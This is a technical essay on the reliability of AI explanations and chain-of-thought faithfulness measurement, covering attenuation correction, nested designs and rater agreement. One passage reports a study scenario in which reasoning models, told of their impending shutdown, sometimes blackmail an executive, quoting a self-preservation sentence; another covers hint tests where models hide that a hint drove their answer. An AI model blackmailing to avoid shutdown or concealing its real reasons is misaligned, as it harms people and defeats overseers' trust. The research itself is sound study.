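Here ρ stands for reliability. Suppose the researcher takes both scores from the same run of the model. In a run where the model writes more about income, its decision may also depend more on income. If the errors in the two scores correlate at 0.5, the second term adds 0.25 in the invented example. The observed correlation becomes 0.62, which is above both the ceiling of 0.46 for the pair and the ceiling of 0.59 for a perfectly reliable criterion. If the true scores were unrelated, the researcher would still observe a correlation of 0.25. This shared variation is error when the claim is about applications, but part of what the researcher wants to measure when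 the claim is about individual runs.

Li and Ni found that the errors in two scores of how hard an image is for a classifier correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. Shared errors can lower a correlation as well as raise it, as Li and Ni show by simulating a moving point whose recorded positions contain noise. They estimated whether each step tends to continue in the direction of the previous one. An error in a recorded position distorts the steps before and after it in opposite directions, so steady movement looks like movement back and forth. The estimated correlation was off by 0.44 on average when both steps came from the same recording, but by only 0.0007 when they came from two independent recordings and the estimate was corrected for reliability. The correction alone can't remove a term that shared errors add to a correlation, because dividing by a reliability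 only rescales the correlation.

Finally, the bound limits only the validity coefficient, and modern accounts do not reduce validity to a correlation. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick described validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score. A correlation with a criterion is one piece of that evidence. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On their account a noisy score can be valid. A score can also correlate well with a criterion and be invalid, for example if the number of sentences about income and the causal measure correlate only because both rise with the length of the application.

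### Correcting for attenuation

Charles Spearman's 1904 paper also reversed the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate the true-score correlation. In the invented example, 0.37/0.46 recovers the original 0.80. Li and Ni note that this works only if each unit's errors cancel out over many repetitions, the two scores do not share errors, and no single replicate raises or lowers every score together.

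A corrected correlation estimates how scores would correlate if they had no measurement error, but real scores do have error. An auditor who reads one explanation per decision is using a score that correlates at 0.37 with the causal measure, even if the corrected value is 0.80. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* gives a similar warning about its automatic scorer, whose corrected correlation for fluency is 0.83. That figure is an upper bound on the scorer's performance and should not be taken as the human standard, because a single human rater reaches only 0.60 to 0.62.

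The correction also treats estimated reliabilities as exact. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, points out that the Hunter–Schmidt confidence interval for corrected correlations assumes the reliabilities are known, and proposes a more conservative method whose intervals cover the true value far more often in small samples.

Li and Ni show that Spearman's correction can fail badly. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 classes and about 500 training images per class, and compared two scores of image difficulty. EL2N is the size of the classifier's error on an image early in training. Dynamic uncertainty is how much the classifier's probability for the right answer fluctuates during training. They averaged each score over two training runs, correlated the averages within each class, and applied the correction. In 70 of the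 100 classes, the result was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a correlation, and the largest was about 24,000.

Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. A negative product of reliabilities has no real square root, so Li and Ni replaced any product below one billionth with one billionth. The size of the largest value partly reflects that choice. They also used the same two runs to calculate the correlation and the reliabilities. They present the results as an illustration of failure, not as estimates.

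When reliability is low, a corrected correlation can be far off because the correction divides by a small, uncertain number. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and both reliabilities are 0.2, so the observed correlation is 0.08. If a study overestimates one reliability as 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.28. If it underestimates that reliability as 0.01, the corrected correlation is 1.79. In Li and Ni's simulations with 50 units, three replicates and a reliability of 0.1, the corrected value exceeded 1 in magnitude in more than 60% of cases.

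Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the corrected value is infinite even if the correlation is computed from one set of runs and the reliabilities from another, counting only the cases in which both reliability estimates are positive. The squared corrected value contains one divided by the estimated reliability. Suppose the chance that this estimate falls in a small interval just above zero is proportional to the interval's width. An estimate between 0.001 and 0.01 is then a tenth as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1, but one divided by the estimate is ten times larger. Each further tenfold step towards zero therefore adds the same amount to the average, and because there are infinitely many steps, the average is infinite.

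The proof doesn't require normally distributed noise. Any particular corrected value is finite, and the chance of an estimate just above zero falls exponentially as the number of units grows. The problem therefore matters mainly in small studies of unreliable scores, which can easily include studies of explanations that use a few dozen prompts. Cutting impossible values back to 1 works poorly. In simulations with 50 units, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, it gave a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 without any correction.

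### A correction that can decline

Li and Ni's alternative first uses an F-test to check whether each reliability is distinguishable from zero. The test compares MSB/MSW, the ratio of the two mean squares behind the ICC, with a threshold. In the loan table with four prompts, the ratio is 13/0.75 = 17.3, above the 10% level threshold of 2.9, so the score passes. With only prompts B and D, the ratio is 3, below the threshold of 4.5, so the score fails. If either measure fails, the method returns the uncorrected correlation and marks it as declined.

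If both pass, the method divides by upper confidence bounds on the reliabilities instead of the estimates. For the mean of three runs in the four-prompt table, the estimate was 0.94 and the bound is 0.99. Dividing by a higher reliability makes the correction smaller, so the method tends to correct too little. At the 10% level, the corrected value has at least an 80% chance of being no larger in magnitude than the value the true reliabilities would give.

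In the simulations with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, the method left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time and was about as accurate as no correction. With 500 units, it did so 12% of the time and cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. It helped little when the sample was small and the true correlation was high. With 50 units and a true correlation of 0.8, the error was 0.42, compared with 0.43 uncorrected and 0.29 for a rival method based on resampling. In small samples, the method mainly helps by avoiding absurd values. It does not give an interval for the true correlation, and an interval that Li and Ni computed separately averaged about 1.9 in width at a reliability of 0.2, out of a possible 2.

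The guarantees assume normally distributed noise with the same variance and the same number of replicates for every unit. Sentence counts may well violate the equal-variance assumption, because explanations with more sentences about a factor have more room to vary. When Li and Ni simulated noise that grew strongly with the score, the upper bounds covered the true reliability in 79% to 84% of cases instead of the intended 90%. They added a check for this pattern and a wider bound to use when it appears, but did not measure how accurate the correction is with the wider bound.

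The test doesn't detect correlated errors either. Li and Ni address those by taking EL2N from one training run, dynamic uncertainty from another, and the reliabilities from two more. Across all 50,000 images, the observed correlation was 0.64 and the corrected one was 0.88. A version that took both difficulty scores from the same runs gave 0.94. Shared errors would push the result in that direction, although the true value is unknown. A study of explanations could do the same by taking the explanation score from one run of each prompt and the causal measure from another.

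### Corrections in published work on language models

Some research on the internals of language models already corrects for reliability. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found the main direction in which their activations differ. Vicidomini computed a separate direction for each category of fact in 14 small models, then compared the arrangement of these directions across models, using 528 cosines, one for each pair of categories. Cosines can be compared between models because they do not depend on a model's coordinates, which Li and Ni found to be largely arbitrary from one training run to the next.

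Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.798 after correction for each model's measured reliability. Without the correction, two models with the same arrangement could appear to differ because the directions in one were noisy. But a corrected figure is hard to interpret without the reliabilities. A corrected agreement of 0.798 would correspond to an observed agreement of 0.72 if both reliabilities were 0.9, and 0.40 if both were 0.5. The errors in the two models should also be independent, because if a researcher computes both models' directions from the same statements, peculiarities of those statements can make the models look more alike.

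*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the observed correlations, the reliabilities and the corrected values side by side. The paper studies how well concepts pass from one language model to another in words. One model labels texts according to a prompt, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another model sees the labelled texts and writes a prompt meant to produce the same labels. The first model then applies both prompts to new texts, and the "recovery" score measures how much information the two sets of labels share. The reconstructed prompt resembles an explanation because it describes in words the rule behind a model's labels, although the method is not an interpretability tool.

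Spangher and colleagues tested whether recovery is a valid measure by trying roughly 10 to 30 versions of the prompt for each criterion and correlating recovery with the accuracy of the labels. Their standard of accuracy was rough, because it counted a criterion as present when a human commenter had mentioned it. They estimated each reliability by splitting the data in half and correlating the halves.

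| Domain | Observed correlation | Half-length reliability of recovery | Half-length reliability of accuracy | Corrected with half-length values | Corrected with full-length values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Creative writing | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Humour | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
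| Code review | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Press releases | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The correlation between halves is the reliability of a measure half as long as the one in use. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to full length, which raises the peer review reliabilities from 0.66 and 0.51 to 0.80 and 0.68. The observed correlations use the full data, so the full-length reliabilities in the last column are the appropriate ones. Spangher and colleagues disclose that an earlier version of their table mixed half-length and full-length reliabilities. Code review ranked second in that version, at 0.62, but ranks fourth when all the reliabilities are full-length. In the main text, they still report 0.62 for code review, next to an overall range of 0.37 to 0.68 from the full-length column, without noting there that these are corrected values.

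The corrected values are also uncertain. The 95% interval for press releases runs from −0.04 to 0.88. For peer review, with half-length reliabilities, 42% of the resampled datasets gave a corrected correlation above 1.

Selection is a more serious problem than noise in some rows. For peer review, mathematics and humour, the table includes only criteria on which the labelling model reached a minimum accuracy, a restriction Spangher and colleagues applied after the fact. Across all the mathematics criteria, the observed correlation was 0.03 instead of 0.35, and with the reliabilities in the table, the full-length correction would raise 0.03 only to about 0.05. The table's correlations are also across different prompts for the same criterion. Between criteria, recovery and accuracy correlated at only 0.09 to 0.17, which Spangher and colleagues consider within noise, so the table does not show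 that models label criteria with higher recovery more accurately.

### The information ceiling of a probe

Spangher and colleagues also report that, even without measurement error, two sets of labels cannot share more information than the first set contains. Each label carries one bit of information if a model answers yes for half the texts, but only 0.29 bits if it answers yes for 5% of them. In the second case, a reconstruction of the prompt can recover at most 0.29 bits per label.

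A probe is limited in the same way, because it cannot extract more information about a statement's truth than the activations contain. In Vicidomini's experiments, every statement ends in a full stop, and the probe reads the activations at that position. Before the first layer, those activations are the same for a true statement and its false counterpart, so no probe can do better than chance on them, however often a researcher repeats the measurement.

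Later in the network, the activations do differ. Vicidomini tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, measuring performance as the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. On 45 pairs of common facts, a probe that could use all the activations reached 0.989, and the single truth direction reached 0.938. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the scores were 0.841 and 0.638. Rerunning the single direction and averaging the results would reduce random error, but it would not recover information outside that direction. A more flexible classifier might extract more information from the same activations than the full probe did.

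## When the same prompt yields different chains of thought, is the difference error?

Suppose a model screens the same loan application twice. In the first run, its chain of thought focuses on the applicant's low income and ends in a refusal. In the second, it focuses on the applicant's clean credit history and ends in an approval. A test-retest study would count the change in reasons as error, but each chain may describe its own run correctly, because the model may have weighed the application differently the second time.

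The argument for calling the difference error is that most readers of an explanation care about more than one run. An auditor, for example, wants to know how the model treats similar applicants. Future decisions will use other random seeds, so a reason that appears under one seed but not another is a poor guide to them. Mustahsan and colleagues take this view of AI agents when they attribute variance between runs of the same query to the agent's inconsistency. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly recommends test-retest studies to measure how much a language model's responses to one input vary by chance. On this view, the true score is the average over all runs of the prompt, and a single chain of thought is a noisy sample.

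The opposing argument is that a reasoning model's computation is itself partly random. Each new word in a chain of thought becomes part of the input for the next, so two runs that diverge early go on to process different text. Macar and colleagues contrast this with a model that answers immediately, in a single pass that follows one fixed path from input to output. If two runs reached their answers by different routes, a method that gave both the same explanation would be wrong about at least one of them.

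Their hiring experiment shows how low test-retest reliability can fall even when nothing is wrong with the explanations. The share of runs that ended in yes averaged 46% across the eight prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A yes-or-no score has an error variance of p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's share of yes answers, so we can calculate that differences between the prompts accounted for only about 8% of the variance in single answers. A score taken from the chain of thought that matched the answer in every run would therefore have a test-retest reliability of only 0.08. An ordinary mix of prompts would give a higher figure, because Macar and colleagues chose these eight for their variable answers.

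A model may arrive at its answer before it writes any reasons, in which case two chains can differ even though the same process produced both answers. Comparing the chains won't reveal this, because the text can differ whether the process changed or only the wording did. A researcher has to alter the chain and check whether the answer changes.

An explanation requested after a fixed answer is a simpler case, because a second request can't change what produced the answer. If one explanation gives low income as the decisive reason and another gives credit history, at least one is wrong. If they only name different factors, they can both be true, because decisions have several causes and a short explanation omits some of them. But what a reader learns from a single explanation still depends on chance. If explanations are scored on whether they mention income, this variation counts as error.

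### Resampling from inside a chain

Macar and colleagues consider even an average over a handful of chains insufficient to support a causal claim. Their method cuts a chain just before a chosen sentence and has the model write many new continuations from there. The original sentence mattered if the answers shift when the model replaces it with one that has a different meaning.

A model often restates a discarded idea a few sentences later, which hides the idea's effect. Macar and colleagues therefore resample each time the idea returns. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. They then measure its effect using only the continuations in which it never appears.

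They applied this to a scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues devised in 2025. The model plays a company's email assistant and reads messages showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Models sometimes blackmail the executive, and their chains of thought can include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could easily take as the motive.

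For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. In all four models, self-preservation sentences were the least resilient category, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. They also had very little effect on the outcome, about 0.001 to 0.003 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. If there were only two, equally likely outcomes, this would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. This result depended on removing restated ideas, because a simpler version of the measure rated all the categories about equally.

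Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding but not a definitive one, because they examined only text, and a model's internal representations may not match what it writes. The result also comes from a single scenario. A language model sorted the sentences into categories, and random sorting errors would make the categories look more alike than they are. However, the sorting instructions gave the self-preservation label priority over the others, even for sentences that also contained a plan. If this priority changed the category's measured effect at all, it should have increased it.

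Whether variation between chains is error can therefore depend on the sentence. We learn little about what leads to blackmail in this scenario from whether a run mentions survival, and more from how the plans differ.

Correlating sentences with answers across many runs would not separate the two kinds. In the hiring experiment, 99% of the runs that contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in no, but the sentence had almost no effect of its own because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

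A further experiment suggests that small differences between chains can matter even when neither chain mentions what caused them. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions where the hint made that option at least 10 percentage points more likely, they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint and had it continue from the chain's opening sentences. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of these sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The prompt no longer contained the hint, so its influence must have come through the sentences. Because they picked the chains by hand, the experiment does not show how common such chains are.

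The effect of an edit also depends on where the replacement text comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail chains. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had effects close to zero. Sentences that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. A researcher who tested a chain only with handwritten edits might wrongly conclude that its text had no influence on the answer.

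### A design that separates runs from explanations

Resampling a chain of thought takes a lot of compute, and it does not apply to an explanation requested after the answer. For those, a nested design can separate variation between runs from variation between explanations of the same run. A researcher chooses a set of loan applications, runs the model several times on each, and saves the reasoning and answer from every run. The researcher then requests several explanations of each saved run, in separate sessions so that no explanation can influence another, and scores every explanation more than once, for example on how much weight it gives to income.

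The scores can then differ at four levels. Suppose the total variance is 1.00. Repeated scores of one explanation have a variance of 0.15. Scores of different explanations of one run have a variance of 0.35, so differences between explanations add 0.20. Scores from different runs of one prompt have a variance of 0.60, so differences between runs add 0.25. Differences between prompts add the remaining 0.40.

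Which of these shares count as error depends on the claim. For a claim about the prompt, meaning how the model usually treats this application, only the 0.40 is true-score variance, so a single score has a reliability of 0.40. For a claim about the run, meaning what happened on this occasion, the run's 0.25 is also true-score variance, so the reliability is 0.65.

With r runs per prompt, e explanations per run and s scores per explanation, the error variances are:

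error for the prompt = Var(run)/r + Var(explanation)/(r·e) + Var(scoring)/(r·e·s)

error for the run = Var(explanation)/e + Var(scoring)/(e·s)

| Design | Reliability for the prompt | Reliability for the run |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation, scored once | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| One explanation, scored five times | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Five explanations of one run | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Five runs, each explained once | 0.77 | 0.65 for each run |

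The last three designs all produce five scores per prompt. Five explanations of one run support a strong claim about that run but a much weaker one about the prompt. Even unlimited explanations could not raise reliability for the prompt above 0.40/0.65, or 0.62, because they all describe the same run. An auditor investigating one disputed refusal should therefore request more explanations of that refusal, while an auditor assessing a general policy should run the model again.

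The 0.65 can be misleading because it counts differences between applications, as well as between runs, as true-score variance. Suppose an investigator wants to know why the model refused an application on Monday and approved the same one on Tuesday. Only the variance between runs is then true-score variance, so the reliability of a single score is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.35), or 0.42. With five explanations of each run, it rises to 0.78.

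The design has one fewer level for chains of thought because each run has only one chain, so a researcher cannot hold a run fixed and sample several chains from it. Scoring the same chain again isolates the scoring error, but repetition alone can't separate the remaining variance between runs into real changes in how the model reaches its answer and arbitrary differences in what it writes. Resampling from partway through a chain can help separate them.

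A researcher also has to decide what to hold fixed across requests for an explanation. If each request includes the same saved chain of thought, the explanations may agree only because the model can summarise it. They may vary more if the request includes only the answer, since many different chains could have led to it.

Similar calculations appear in other work on language models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which is about the brands that models recommend, uses generalizability theory to determine whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies the factors that will vary in deployment. Neither paper applies the calculation to repeated explanations of a frozen answer.

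### Studies that hold the answer fixed

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 hold an answer fixed and resample its explanation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They had two small Llama models answer multiple-choice questions without first writing out their reasoning. For each question in the training portion, they then sampled five explanations of the chosen answer at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness. The full dataset links more than 85,000 decisions with about 428,000 explanations.

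Admoni and colleagues scored each explanation by whether it depended on the same words in the question as the answer did. They estimated each word's influence on the answer and on the explanation, then correlated the two rankings. On a set of common-sense questions, with the larger model and the attribution method LIME, the correlation averaged 0.18. The worst of the five explanations averaged 0.05 and the best averaged 0.32.

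Some gap between best and worst is inevitable, because the highest and lowest of any five noisy scores will differ. LIME adds more noise because it estimates influence by removing words at random. But Admoni and colleagues repeated the analysis with Layer Integrated Gradients, which has no random step. The worst explanation then scored 0.34 and the best 0.49, a smaller but still substantial gap, and the gap was between 0.15 and 0.18 in every setting they tested with that method. Those differences must come from the explanations themselves. In one example, the model answered "windy" to a question about sails. Its best explanation was that wind fills the sails, while its worst emphasised calm seas.

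Admoni and colleagues do not report a reliability coefficient, and their published averages are not enough to calculate one because they don't show how much the answers differ from each other. If the scores are roughly normal, the range of five averages 2.33 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.15 implies a standard deviation of about 0.066 between explanations of the same answer. The reliability of one explanation's score would then be 0.70 if the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.36 if it were 0.05. Anyone with access to the individual scores should be able to compute a one-way ICC.

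Other studies compare runs that happen to end in the same answer, which is easier but doesn't settle whether the differences between them are error. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares chains of thought that reached the same correct answer in different languages. In all 21 pairs of languages, the chains could contain different steps, or the same steps in a different order, even when their overall similarity was high. The same was true of two chains in English. Since each chain came from a separate run, the model may have solved the problem in two valid ways. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) likewise reruns the whole task, three times at a temperature of 0.7, and scores the stability of the answers and the reasoning separately.

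*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) kept a document fixed instead of an answer, asking a model the same 44 questions about one scientific paper in eight separate sessions. The average text similarity between sessions was 0.66 overall and 0.75 for questions about which data the paper used. Responses varied more when the question asked for an explanation. The model was explaining the paper's choices, not its own, so this is only indirect evidence that explanations vary more than descriptions do.

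### Asking the same question again

There is more evidence on designs in which the model makes a new decision with each new explanation. For example, Pawar and colleagues compared free and fixed factor names. In their second task, models rated how risky a user's request was. Repeating a query changed 86% of the positions in the ranking with free names and 24% with fixed names, close to the 93% and 24% for financial advisors.

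If two factors swap places, this measure counts two of the three positions as changed, even though the explanation cites the same factors. Its results also need to be compared with chance. A model that picked three of the 18 client details at random would change 94% of the positions on each repeat, so 24% is a large improvement on guessing. In the risk task, each request in the main evaluation contained only three or four of the eight risk categories. A model that listed those in random order would change between 67% and 75% of the positions, so 24% is a smaller improvement there.

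Asking for an explanation can also change how stable the answer is. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert 11 expressions, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", into a number from 0 to 100. For each expression, each model answered ten times with only a number and ten times with a number and a reason of three or four sentences. When a model had to give a reason, its answers usually varied less across repeats, but the differences between models grew. A study of one model would therefore usually find that asking for reasons improved test-retest reliability, but would miss the drop in agreement between models.

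The cause of the improvement is unclear. The requested format put the number before the reason, so if the model followed that order, the written reason could not have made the answer more consistent. The longer instructions may have had their own effect, and Petridis and colleagues tested only one wording of each request. The finding still supports Herrewijnen and colleagues' concern that asking for a self-explanation may influence the decision it is supposed to explain. A reliability coefficient for answers given with explanations does not apply to the same model answering without them.

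The exceptions better show the difference between noise and real variation. For the word "impossible", GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, became much less consistent when it had to explain itself. Sometimes it reasoned its way to a probability near zero, sometimes it chose 50% because it lacked context, and at least once it treated the scale as reversed and gave 90%. These answers contain a lot of error as a measure of what the model means by "impossible". But if the reasons reflect how the model interpreted the question each time, they also show that its interpretations were incompatible, and averaging them into one typical explanation would hide this.

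Several larger models also became less consistent on the word "possible". Human readers split over that word: some place it near zero and others near 50. Petridis and colleagues suggest that asking for reasons may have led the models to interpret the word in several ways too, but with only ten answers per model, they could not test whether the answers formed separate groups.

### Exact repetition and reworded requests

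Even at temperature 0, a setting also called greedy decoding, small numerical differences between runs and unannounced updates to the model can change the output. If the computation were exactly repeatable, every prompt would yield a single chain of thought, and test-retest reliability would be perfect for any set of prompts whose scores differed. Because exact repeatability isn't guaranteed, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends test-retest studies even at temperature 0. The paper also warns that some services store a response and return it when they receive the same query again, in which case a perfect match shows only that the storage works.

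Even an exact repeat of a run doesn't show whether the chain would change under another wording. Suppose that at a crucial point in the chain, the model assigns a probability of 0.51 to continuing with the applicant's income and 0.49 to continuing with the credit history. Greedy decoding will choose income every time. If a harmless rewording moves two percentage points from income to credit history, it will choose credit history every time. The variance between runs is zero under both wordings, but the reasons are just as arbitrary as they were under random sampling. Greedy decoding has turned variation between runs into variation between wordings, which a researcher who uses only one wording can't detect. Random sampling would have shown both reasons, each in about half the runs.

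Psychologists handle a similar problem with parallel forms, which are two versions of a test that should measure the same thing. For language models, the equivalent is a set of prompts that differ in phrasing but not in meaning.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* provides a partial test. Three models classified pairs of records, such as two shops' entries for a camera, as matching or not, and scored how much each field had contributed. The models ran at temperature 0 on ten datasets. The study's performance measures varied by less than 5% over five repetitions, but the explanations depended heavily on the prompt. Kendall's tau, which measured the agreement between a model's rankings of the fields under two different prompts, was often between 0 and 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. A tau of 0 means two rankings order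 half of all pairs of fields the same way, as expected by chance, and a tau of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of the pairs.

The contrast between 5% and these values of tau is weaker than it looks. The 5% refers to averages over whole datasets, and averages can be stable while individual explanations change from run to run. Tau compares individual explanations, but the study does not report a tau for repeated runs of the same prompt. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between prompts would also have appeared between runs.

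The three prompts were not parallel forms either. One asked only for a decision and an explanation, another asked the model to reason step by step, and the third included ten solved examples with explanations. Examples can teach a model what a good explanation looks like, and for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, the explanations of whole fields scored significantly better on faithfulness with examples than with the simple prompt. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect differences in explanation quality, which averaging over the prompts would hide.

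The study also collected explanations in two forms, one with a score for each field and one with a score for each word. Ranking the fields by their own scores often gave an order that had almost no correlation with ranking them by the average score of their words. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the inconsistency, because a long product title with one decisive word and many irrelevant ones will have a low average even if the title should rank first.

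*Same Answer, Different Reasons* reports that a model's reasoning steps can depend more on the language of the question than on its phrasing within one language. Someone who treats language as a random facet would count the variation between languages as error, but a regulator comparing explanations given to French and German applicants would count it as a real difference.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a way to make such decisions explicit by defining consistency as a relation between a model's responses to related inputs. A researcher then has to state which relation between inputs should produce which relation between outputs. A paraphrase of a question should leave the explanation's meaning unchanged, while a change to the applicant's income may call for a different explanation. The definition also shows why "same answer, same explanation" is a poor rule for chains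 of thought, since two runs can reach one answer by different routes. It is a much better rule for repeated explanations of one frozen run. Pres and colleagues propose training models to be more consistent, but say the training must also reward correct outputs, because a model could otherwise satisfy many consistency rules trivially.

Holding the answer fixed would also clarify the evidence on wording. In the study of entity resolution, each prompt asked for a decision and an explanation together, so a new prompt could change how the model decided as well as how it described the decision. A researcher could instead save one decision and word the request for an explanation in several ways, collecting several explanations for each wording. If the explanations varied more between wordings than within them, the extra variation would have to come from the request, because the decision would be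 the same.

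## Do the people and models that judge explanations agree?

Most published faithfulness figures depend on a rater, either a person or another language model, to judge chains of thought. Researchers usually ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the rater checks whether the chain of thought presents the hint as a reason. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches where it does.

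A keyword search is a poor substitute for a rater because, as Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a chain can repeat a hint only to reject it. They therefore used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge and compared its verdicts with their own on 100 chains. The verdicts matched on 80. We calculate from the published error rates that Zaman and Srivastava found an admission of using the hint in 16 chains and the judge found one in 14, with only five chains in common, so a judge that always answered no would have matched them on 84.

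### Kappa, alpha and the direction of disagreement

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the agreement between two raters exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if both raters kept their overall rates but assigned labels without regard to the chains. For gpt-oss-20b, it is 0.16 × 0.14 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.745, so kappa is only 0.22.

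Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each label 1,000 chains:

| | Strict judge: faithful | Strict judge: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge: faithful | 500 | 400 |
| Lenient judge: unfaithful | 0 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 60% of the chains. The lenient judge accepts 90% and the strict judge 50%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20.

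Krippendorff's alpha, which is a different coefficient from Cronbach's alpha, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all raters' pooled labels would differ. Here 1,400 of the 2,000 labels are "faithful", so the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.42 = 0.05. Unlike kappa, alpha can handle more than two raters, missing labels and numerical ratings. For two raters and unordered labels, the two coefficients are equal only if both raters use each label at about the same overall rate, though *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes them as equal for two raters and unordered labels in general.

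Neither coefficient shows the direction of the disagreements. If the 400 disagreements were evenly split, with 200 chains that only the first judge accepted and 200 that only the second accepted, agreement would still be 60% and alpha 0.05. Kappa would be 0.05, lower than in the one-sided case. With an even split, the disagreements may be random slips, many of which a majority vote among more judges would cancel.

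In the table, however, the strict judge never accepts a chain that the lenient judge rejects. The simplest explanation is that they rank the chains the same way but apply different thresholds. A kappa of 0.20 is the highest that two judges with these acceptance rates can reach. Adding similar judges would not resolve the difference. Additional lenient judges would again accept about 90% of the chains, additional strict judges would accept about 50%, and a mixed panel's verdict would depend on how many of each it included.

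Zaman and Srivastava's small sample contains both patterns. The gpt-oss-20b judge reported nine admissions that they had not found and missed 11 that they had. GPT-4o reported only one extra admission and missed 12. It matched their labels on more chains (87), but its labels gave an admission rate of 5%, compared with their 16%. The gpt-oss-20b labels gave 14%, because the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. A judge that is better on individual chains can therefore give a worse estimate of a model's faithfulness rate.

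### Three classifiers on the same chains

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three automatic classifiers on 10,276 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights. The models came from nine families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and OLMo. Young gave each model 498 questions and kept the cases in which it switched to the hinted answer.

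The study used five types of hint:

- Sycophancy: a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
- Consistency: the model chose B in an earlier conversation.
- Metadata: tags around the question contain an answer key.
- Grader: the automated grading system expects B.
- Unethical: someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access.

The simplest classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and rated 74.4% of the chains as faithful. A pipeline that combined these patterns with a panel of three language models rated 82.6% as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, rated 69.7% as faithful. The 74.4% figure is doubtful because the pattern classifier's rates Young reports for the separate hint types average about 82%. The other two figures are consistent with the counts below.

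| Hint | Pipeline rate | Sonnet rate | Faithful by pipeline only | Faithful by Sonnet only | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

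We calculated the last column from the two rates in each row. For sycophancy, the pattern is almost exactly that of the lenient and strict judges, with 883 disagreements in one direction, two in the other, and a kappa close to its maximum. For grader hints, the disagreements are much more evenly split and kappa is less than half its maximum, so a difference in threshold explains little of the disagreement.

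Kappa can be low simply because one label dominates, as with Shergadwala's verdicts. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement and two coefficients that are less sensitive to the imbalance. But the imbalance can't explain the sycophancy result, since the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on only 56.5% of those chains.

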